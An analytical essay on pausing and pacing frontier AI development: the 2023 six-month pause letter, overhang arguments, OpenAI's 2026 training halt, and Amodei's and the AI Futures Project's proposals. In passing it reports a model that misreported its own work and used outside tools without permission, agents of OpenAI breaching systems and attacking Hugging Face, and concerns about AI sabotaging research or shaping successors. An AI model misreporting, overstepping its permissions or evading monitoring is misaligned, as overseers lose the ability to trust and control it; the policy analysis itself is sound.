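Several things other than concern for the public could explain the halt. OpenAI had to repair its research systems after such a breach, as a company with no rivals would have done. Its framework also required it to slow development of a model with critical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Politicians were also threatening to act. Anthropic and Meta had security incidents of their own that summer, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Rep. Lieu's website.

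Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) lists more cynical explanations: developers wanted to cut spending before going public, had run out of computing power, or hoped to keep newcomers out. The breach and the Astra results explain the timing better than any of these. OpenAI could also have cited its April 2025 clause about careless rivals as a way out, but neither of its August statements mentions it.

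Competition may have contributed to the breach itself. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training and tests in which models could use tools. A company in less of a hurry might have monitored everything, but a misjudgment about which work was risky would explain the gap equally well.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer giving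 up a release over safety.

OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by being careful at that moment. It already had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, and after the summer's breach another incident would have been very damaging. The decision that OpenAI's safety staff favored may therefore also have been in its commercial interest.

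OpenAI was level with Anthropic in October but fell behind in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 might have given OpenAI the lead for a few weeks in October, but Fable 5.2 was such a large advance that OpenAI probably wouldn't have kept that lead.

### Whether a company can stop alone

OpenAI stopped training its newest models for two weeks without an agreement or an order from anyone. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down by itself without help from regulators, but OpenAI's pause shows that this isn't literally true.

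They presumably mean that a company can't stop without losing its place to rivals. The record doesn't support this for short delays. OpenAI took first place on the ECI soon after its halt, and Anthropic kept first place through the government's order. But every delay since ChatGPT came out has been shorter than the 13 weeks that rivals typically need to match a record score. Only the first Claude was held back longer, when Anthropic had almost no customers to lose and far smaller bills.

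These cases also provide little evidence about the effects of halting training. Except for OpenAI's halt that summer, which covered only part of its training, developers delayed or interrupted the use of finished models and remained free to build the next ones. No leading developer has stopped all training of larger models for a year, which would be longer than any lead a developer has held since GPT-4. During such a halt, the company would still have to pay for chips, and rivals would make offers to its researchers.

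Another argument is that a developer achieves little by stopping alone, because the others carry on. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding Claude back, and GPT-5.5 Pro while Mythos was available only to selected users. There is no evidence in any of the five cases that a rival slowed down because the developer had. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint has only about a quarter of the effect of a common rule.

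However, a delay can be worthwhile even if no rival copies it. OpenAI used its halt to secure the systems where it trains and tests its models. This reduced the chance of another breach by its own agents. The argument that stopping alone is pointless is much stronger for dangers that any developer could cause than for faults in one company's model or security.

### Dissent from inside

Some of the people closest to these decisions think the companies have been far too willing to race. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, which fits Amodei's account of competition for staff.

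In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a similar complaint. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself, and that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

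Resignations show that informed people object, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Coxon and Hubinger were also mainly describing where the race is heading, so even a company that handled every release in 2026 well would not have addressed their concerns.

Amodei replies to this kind of criticism that Anthropic can do more good by leading the field. The race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", he writes, because a leader can do more to raise other developers' standards. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two. But he says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. For example, Anthropic requires customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, a rule that it says hurts its business with customers.

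Some evidence supports Amodei's view. Other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and after Anthropic volunteered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a White House agreement encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. It is harder to show that Anthropic had to be in the lead to achieve this. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and Amodei accepts that the approach works to some extent from behind.

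Anthropic's lead has not made its rivals support every safeguard either. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Each record Anthropic sets also gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, and nobody has found a way to weigh that pressure against the safeguards the two companies have copied.

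Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's policy does not specify what evidence would change that belief, and it does not commit the company to stopping if a careless rival were close behind.

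## The six-month pause proposed in 2023

No leading developer has ever stopped training larger models altogether. The best-known call for all of them to stop at once is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technology. It asked every developer to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it wanted governments to impose the pause if developers could not arrange it quickly.

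During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the rules. Developers would also help governments set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. Existing products could stay on the market, and research on smaller models could continue.

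To support the pause, the institute also quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a month earlier, which said that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree on how fast their training compute could grow. The institute responded, "That point is now."

### Who signed, and what followed

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by March 29, according to Fortune (2023), including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also names the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and some engineers at DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, signed too, as his institute, Mila, reported in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The number of signatories eventually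 reached 31,810.

People shared the letter before its planned release, and someone added false names to the list of signatories. Critics said the Future of Life Institute was feeding hype about AI and distracting from harms that AI was already causing. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that it cared about present harms too, and that general AI might be closer than most people expected.

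No developer announced a pause. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, later said he had never expected an immediate one. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether AI should go "full steam ahead", and he thought the letter was an overwhelming success by that measure. US senators held hearings, hundreds of executives and academics signed a statement in May comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain called an AI safety summit for November. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also just brought AI to wide public attention.

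### The argument in four premises

The letter isn't written as a formal argument, but its case for a pause depends on four claims:

1. Developers are in a race that none of them can control.
2. Models more powerful than GPT-4 may be dangerous, and nobody can reliably predict how.
3. A pause would give people time to make those models safer.
4. Developers could carry out a pause, or governments could impose one.

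Someone can reject one kind of slowdown and still favor another. Amodei, for example, thinks a pause in 2023 would have been a waste but supports pacing now.

### Whether developers were trapped in a race

OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors in March 2023. GPT-4 stayed first on the ECI for almost a year, so OpenAI could have paused for six months and probably still been first at the end. This suggests OpenAI was unwilling rather than unable to pause. But it couldn't know how long its lead would last, because Google had declared a code red three months earlier and OpenAI could not see what Google was training.

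In September 2023, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". His account is second-hand and he named none of them, and an executive gives up nothing by telling a campaigner that they would stop if everyone else did. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he started xAI, which could mean either that he felt pressure to compete or that his support for a pause was insincere.

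If the executives meant what they said, a pause that covered all their companies would have given them what they wanted. The institute itself argued that a public commitment by every developer would relieve the pressure on each. But its letter could not secure that commitment, and a developer that stopped first would have had to trust the others to follow.

### Whether the next models were dangerous

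The institute's evidence of danger came from systems that already existed. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model designed to find new medicines could propose new chemical weapons. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out computers. These examples show that models could be misused and deceive people, but they provide little evidence about whether the next model would be catastrophic.

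*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a debate later in 2023 about pausing AI in general, argues that dangerous behavior will probably show up first in a mild form, while people can still correct it. The essay's reasons are that developers could already align GPT-4 (make it try to do what people want) fairly well and that capabilities improve gradually.

Particular abilities can still come as a surprise when progress is gradual on average, as research on emergent abilities found. One of GPT-4's testers also said that some of the model's dangerous abilities took two months to discover. So the institute could reasonably say that nobody knew what the next model would do, though this is far from showing that it would do something terrible.

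Much of the disagreement is about which side has the burden of proof. In the letter, the institute wants developers to show that a powerful system's effects will be positive before they build it. *AI pause will likely backfire* puts the burden on supporters of a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. Evidence was thin in early 2023, so whichever side had to prove its case would probably have failed.

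### "What would you do with the extra time?"

The most influential objection is that the time would have been wasted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and could do little deception or hacking, so studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so another year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

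*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that most of the theories researchers developed before GPT-3, when they had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, turned out to be useless or misleading. A pause would have forced researchers to go on testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4.

But the essay's own examples of progress are partly evidence against its argument. It praises training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its answers against written principles. Researchers developed both on models weaker than GPT-4, so useful safety research was clearly possible at that level, and in March 2023 outsiders had barely begun to study GPT-4. Amodei's argument is stronger for dangers that only more capable models pose, such as a swarm of hacking agents like OpenAI's, which nobody could have investigated in 2023.

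Other supporters of a pause wanted the time mainly for slower work outside the models. *We're Not Ready*, another essay from 2023, argues that computer security strong enough to protect a dangerous model could take years to build, and that even decades might not be enough for the necessary breakthroughs in alignment. It puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10% and concludes that the world should ideally pause at once. Regulators also need staff, governments need to negotiate treaties, and inspectors need ways to check what a data centre is doing. None of this work requires experiments on a model stronger than GPT-4. These supporters valued the delay itself because it would give slow institutions more time.

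This answers Amodei's question but makes the six-month figure harder to justify. The institute admitted that its list of reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would build political will for them. In September 2023 Tegmark wanted larger models to wait until they could meet agreed safety standards, however long that took. The words "at least" in the letter were therefore important, because someone who read it as a request for one short break would have underestimated what its organisers wanted.

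Some of the safety work proposed for the pause happened without one. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies in 2023. The Future of Life Institute had asked for shared rules and independent audits, but each company wrote its own rules and kept the right to change them.

Delaying advanced AI also has a downside if the technology would save lives. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, weighs this downside against the reduction in risk from AI. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks a delay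 of a few years could easily meet this standard if the initial risk is fairly high. For a six-month delay, the required reduction halves to between 0.05 and 0.5 points. Amodei's objection is that research on GPT-4 might have reduced the risk by less than that.

### Whether a pause was feasible

The institute thought a pause was feasible because very few companies could train anything larger than GPT-4. It suggested using training compute to measure how powerful a model was. As a precedent, it cited the biologists who stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California set safety rules. Those biologists, however, were not competing for billions of dollars in investment. The institute also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

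A harder problem was that nobody outside the companies could have checked whether they had paused. Tegmark pointed out that big data centres use so much power that they are visible from space, and that few companies make the chips. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out what a working "pause button" would need, including technical limits on chips, a way to trace them, and authorities with the power to enforce the rules. The paper, published more than two years after the letter, ends by urging governments and companies to start planning.

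In the six months after the letter, it would have been hard to tell from outside whether companies were observing the pause. No company released a model that beat GPT-4 on the ECI until February 2024, so the public record looks much as it would have if everyone had complied. Yet Google was probably training Gemini Ultra, which used more than twice GPT-4's compute, during some of that time.

### The overhang objection

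Even a pause that everyone obeyed might do harm if chips and ideas accumulated in the meantime. The unused chips would create a compute overhang, which is computing power that developers could use for training but have not yet used. Once the pause ended, developers could put all of it into new models and make several steps of progress at once. Researchers and governments would then have less time to react to each new ability than if development had never stopped.

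A month before the letter, Altman used the same idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to argue for building artificial general intelligence soon. He argued that building it early would probably mean "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". If chips keep improving anyway, an AI that reaches human level sooner will have less spare computing power to expand into, so people will have longer to adapt before something much stronger follows.

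Lovely replied in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman was working to expand the world's supply of chips. This inconsistency doesn't refute Altman's argument, but it does expose a weak point. Developing AI sooner leaves less spare computing power only if the chip supply grows at a rate that doesn't depend on AI's progress. If AI's success makes companies build chips faster, hurrying creates some of the spare computing power it was supposed to avoid.

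#### How much would build up

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If the computing power available for training kept growing at that rate during a pause of t years, the largest possible run afterward would be 5^t times the size of the largest before it. For a six-month pause, that is √5, or about 2.2 times the size. The table compares this with slower growth, using Epoch AI's figures for sales of AI computing power and for chip performance per dollar.

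| What continues during the pause | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute at the old rate (5× a year) | 2.2× | 5× | 25× |
| Growth only as fast as chip sales (2.5× a year) | 1.6× | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| Better chips only, with budgets frozen (1.49× a year) | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2.2× |

The top row shows what developers would have reached without a pause. Even if the first new model reached that level, it would only return to the old trend, not exceed it. Developers cannot save idle chip time for a later run, so a developer could overshoot the trend only by saving money during the pause and buying more chips than it otherwise would have, if manufacturers could supply them.

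A 2.2-fold increase in compute was also small by the standards of the time. OpenAI had used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, 2.2 times the compute would have reduced the loss of a model like Chinchilla by only about 1.5%. In 2023, six months of progress raised ECI scores by about 3 points.

The overhang objection is much stronger against long pauses than short ones. *AI pause will likely backfire* assumes that chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which makes AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. At the same rate, they would be only 15% faster after six months. The objection is therefore weak against the letter's six-month pause, unless that pause was likely to last much longer than proposed.

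Governments could also lift the limit in steps. Suppose that after six months the largest permitted training run was the size of GPT-4's, and the limit then doubled every two months. The limit would catch up with the old trend of fivefold growth a year in just under four months. *AI pause will likely backfire* doubts that politicians would manage such an orderly process and expects the pause to end in a rushed or haphazard way.

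#### Whether companies would keep buying chips

AI developers would almost certainly keep adding computing capacity during a six-month pause. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and upgrading a chip factory takes about as long, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Most chips that arrived during the pause would have been ordered before it began. A pause of several years might discourage investors, because much of the spending depends on the hope of better models, but some demand for chips would remain because customers would still pay to use existing models.

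But chips that serve customers aren't idle. A developer that wanted them for training after a pause would have to reduce service to those customers or wait for more chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) uses the early web to show how quickly a technology can spread when its ingredients, in that case computers and modems, are already in place. By 2026 AI was short of computing power, so a pause then would have left less of it unused than the table suggests.

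#### Whether methods would keep improving

The letter allowed experiments on models up to the level of GPT-4, and most of the search for better methods happens on smaller models. OpenAI spent most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on final training runs. Reasoning models, the biggest improvement in method since the letter, did not depend on a record-sized run. A six-month halt to the largest runs would have delayed tests of ideas that work only at large scale, but it would probably not have slowed other research much.

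This makes such a pause weak as well as potentially risky. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of delaying one large initial training run by six weeks while other research continued. In the model, dangerous abilities arrived only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In 2023, when more of the progress came from larger runs, the same kind of halt would probably have caused a longer delay.

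#### Whether the catch-up would be sudden

After a six-month pause, progress might resume at its old rate, leaving every later model six months late, or it might jump immediately to where it would have been without the pause. *Cruxes for overhang*, a forum post on the question, puts the answer "somewhere in the middle" but does not specify where.

One way to estimate a middle case is to assume that progress depends on all the computing power developers have used so far. After a pause they have to do the work they missed, but with more computing power each month than they had before. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an advance originally due t years after the start of a six-month pause arrives after

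ln(5^t + √5 − 1) / ln 5 years.

| When the advance was due | If progress resumes at the old rate | If it depends on all compute used | If it returns to trend at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months after the pause begins | 6 months late | 3.3 months late | On time |
| 12 months | 6 months late | 1.6 months late | On time |
| 24 months | 6 months late | 11 days late | On time |

In the middle column, institutions would get extra months at first, but almost none of the delay would be left by the time much stronger models arrived. That would disappoint people who wanted the time for its own sake. The overhang objection therefore conflicts with the hope of a lasting delay, because the more completely developers catch up, the greater the danger of a sudden advance and the less a pause achieves.

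*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for historical examples and found no clear case. In the discussion that followed, the best candidate was the period of naval limits between the world wars. Total tonnage figures seem to show that the US navy, and perhaps Italy's, caught up afterwards, but that the other great powers' navies did not. A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to be very reassured by the lack of clear examples.

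#### Whether catching up is dangerous

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that catching up after a pause can make the pause safer, although overhang is usually presented as an obvious danger. In the paper's model, a pause in which nobody learns anything adds risk because people live with the current AI system for longer, but it also reduces risk because development then moves faster and people spend less time with each later system. A pause early in the dangerous period lowers total risk, since the current system is fairly safe and many riskier stages are still to come. In the paper's example, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises total risk.

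This result depends on each advance carrying the same risk however quickly it comes. If doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the rate of problems, because people have no time to notice and fix them, rapid catch-up could make a pause harmful. That seems plausible for a long pause followed by a burst of progress. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause, warns that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. Such harm is much less plausible for a 2.2-fold increase in 2023.

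Unused computing power could also make a long agreement harder to keep. In a model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader when a pause begins. After both have complied for two years, growth in computing power has cut that time to less than six months, so a developer that cheats benefits sooner and inspectors have less time to catch it.

### GPT-4 as the limit

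Events over the next three years suggest that GPT-4 was far too low a limit for separating safe models from catastrophic ones. GPT-4's time horizon was about five minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Developers released dozens of models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. In August 2026, more than three years after the letter, OpenAI first warned that one of its models might have critical hacking abilities. March 2023 was much too early for a pause meant to begin just before models became that dangerous.

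Training compute also proved a poor way to define "more powerful than GPT-4". DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 with a fraction of its compute, and GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4. A fixed limit on compute would have allowed many models that the institute wanted to stop. A limit on ability would have covered them, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until at least part of its training is finished.

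Supporters of the letter can still point out that a pause was easier to organise in 2023. Only a handful of companies could then have trained anything stronger than GPT-4, but by November 2024, 16 companies had passed it on one leaderboard. The slow work the institute wanted to start was also far from finished in 2026. In September of that year, Amodei was asking for outside evaluators inside every leading developer and common limits on the rate of progress, both similar to what the institute had asked for.

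The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement does not use an existing model as the threshold or specify a number of months.

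## Rules that would slow all leading developers at once

The 2023 letter proposed the simplest rule for all developers, a halt to all training above a fixed level. By late 2026, people inside and outside the leading developers had proposed several others, most of which would let development continue more slowly.

### What each kind of rule limits

A full pause stops every developer from training models above some level, whether or not anyone has found a particular danger. A conditional pause stops training only if something specified happens, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability. Pacing lets development continue but limits its speed. A safety requirement, such as an audit, may also slow developers as a side effect, though a developer that hires enough testers may lose no time.

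| Kind of rule | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Training of more capable models | The six-month pause proposed in 2023 |
| Conditional pause | Training or use of a model that crosses a danger threshold without matching safeguards | Capability thresholds in Amodei's November 2026 outline |
| Pacing | Computing power for research, or the use of new models in research | A 15% cap on research computing, or a 60- to 90-day waiting period |
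| Safety requirement | Nothing directly, though checks may delay release or internal use | The audits in the White House Accord |

People use "pacing" in two senses. In the first, it means preventing a runaway acceleration while leaving today's speed alone. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Amodei uses the second, stronger sense and writes that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models now.

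The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes something closer to Eth's version. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. The rules wouldn't slow a developer until it crossed a threshold, at which point it would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications.

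### How insiders changed their position

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

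This was a request only for the ability to slow down, so someone content with the current pace could sign it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. That matters if developers are in an assurance game, where each will go slowly only if it believes the others will. Ilya Sutskever warned that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

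Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on September 12, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

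His plan had three steps. Each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all expressed support within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between competitors on something so critical. But no rule existed yet, so their support did not require them to do anything.

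David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He was right that a company can slow down by itself, since OpenAI had stopped some of its training that summer without asking anyone. But in Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. It is also legally harder for companies to slow down together than alone.

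### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a promise by several rivals to improve their products more slowly could be seen as one. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) takes the opposing view that the companies should stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

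Antitrust concerns about an agreement to slow research are reasonable, because it would spare each company the cost of keeping up with the others, and customers would wait longer for better AI. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, regulators judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan would treat agreements about safety and research speed differently from agreements about prices or output. However, the model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

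A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem that a private deal among AI companies would raise, because companies that obey a legal limit are not agreeing among themselves to restrict competition. The companies might still have too much influence over how the government writes the law. Each company could also publish its own use of computing power without any agreement with the others.

### Evaluators inside the companies

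Someone has to check that companies obey a common rule. Amodei proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic promised in September to do this whatever its rivals did, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work.

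In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies could stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, writing that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees around them would eventually apply for jobs there, while those who earned the same would be taking money from people with a stake in the company. He thinks the arrangement could resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed.

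METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn partly answers Karpf's objection, because it drew attention to how close the company was to its own danger threshold. But Anthropic also decided which evidence the public could see. In November Amodei proposed legally requiring all leading developers to give evaluators access, which would provide the state backing Karpf says they lack. That requirement alone would not settle who pays the evaluators or stop them from hoping for a job at the company.

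### Amodei's outline of a law

Amodei published his outline on November 30. It would apply only to companies at or near the highest capability reached, and it has five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks, including the risk of theft, whenever they began to train a new leading model or to use it internally.
- Government agencies or testers they license would test these models.
- Every leading developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
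- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. A government agency could extend this waiting period.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Only the waiting period directly limits speed. The thresholds amount to a conditional pause, and the other three parts are safety requirements. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

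The government could block an internal training run as well as a release. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh calls this close to a licence to train and the most far-reaching idea in the outline. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, which is understandable after a US order took Claude Fable 5 away from customers for 19 days. Lifland supports giving the government power to block training but expects its judgments to be disputed under any process, because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably.

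Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay for OpenAI hours later. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. According to Parekh, they did not specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

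Anthropic adopted weaker versions of some of its proposals without waiting for a law. It promised not to use a new leading model in capability research for the first 14 days after training, though staff could use it for safety and security work. It postponed the main training run for its next model from November until at least January. It also stopped general releases of new leading models until it had better tools to detect misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

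### How much time a waiting period would buy

A 90-day waiting period would delay progress by much less than 90 days for each model, because researchers could keep using the previous one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a generous estimate of the delay Anthropic's 14-day wait could cause. If it takes six more generations of Claude before the company can no longer control its AI, and nothing improves during the waits, the waits would add a total of 6 × 14 = 84 days.

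Lifland's estimates are lower because they allow for research that continues during the wait:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant by itself, unless regulators compared each new model with the last one that had completed the wait.

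Häggström thinks the approach is far too weak. He compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop. He wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't, because he believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would also prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. They think researchers will need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, whereas Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk. No measurement can settle how long this research will take. But the delay Lifland estimates, five months or less, is well short of even the year or two Amodei wants, so Amodei would need the capability thresholds or some other rule to provide the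 rest.

A waiting period could still be useful because it would give testers time to find out whether a model was deceptive before developers let it work on its successors. Even 14 days might be enough to catch an obvious fault, though probably not a subtle one.

### Four designs from the AI Futures Project

A week after the July letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues proposed four rules for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They suggest starting with the simplest and moving to the more demanding ones as the government gets better at enforcing them. They believe the government could require companies to slow down immediately, with almost no preparation.

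The simplest rule is a temporary halt that would require companies to stop improving their best models, including unreleased ones. One way to enforce this is to require them to use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for training. Lifland and colleagues intend the halt as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

The next design sets minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check the shares. They would not have to decide whether each project counted as safety research, because the company would have to publish all the code and results from that 25%, with a few exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would reveal its discoveries to its rivals.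 The government would also measure capability with something like the ECI, preferably including some secret tests, and change the shares if progress was too fast.

Alternatively, the government could limit which models do AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In early December 2026, for example, researchers could have used only models finished by early March. If models gain 14 ECI points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest. If time horizons double every four months, its time horizon is about a fifth as long. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own goals. It works like Amodei's waiting period, but the wait is three to four and a half times as long.

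The most ambitious design is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Over a year, that would still allow a risk of

1 − 0.99^12 = 11%.

A ceiling on risk would let a company go faster if it became safer. Companies might even agree on a kind of AI that was ten times less efficient but easier to control. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best rule if regulators carry it out well. But assessors would have to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one with no past catastrophes to learn from, and an incompetent or malicious government could abuse the rule more easily because it relies on judgment.

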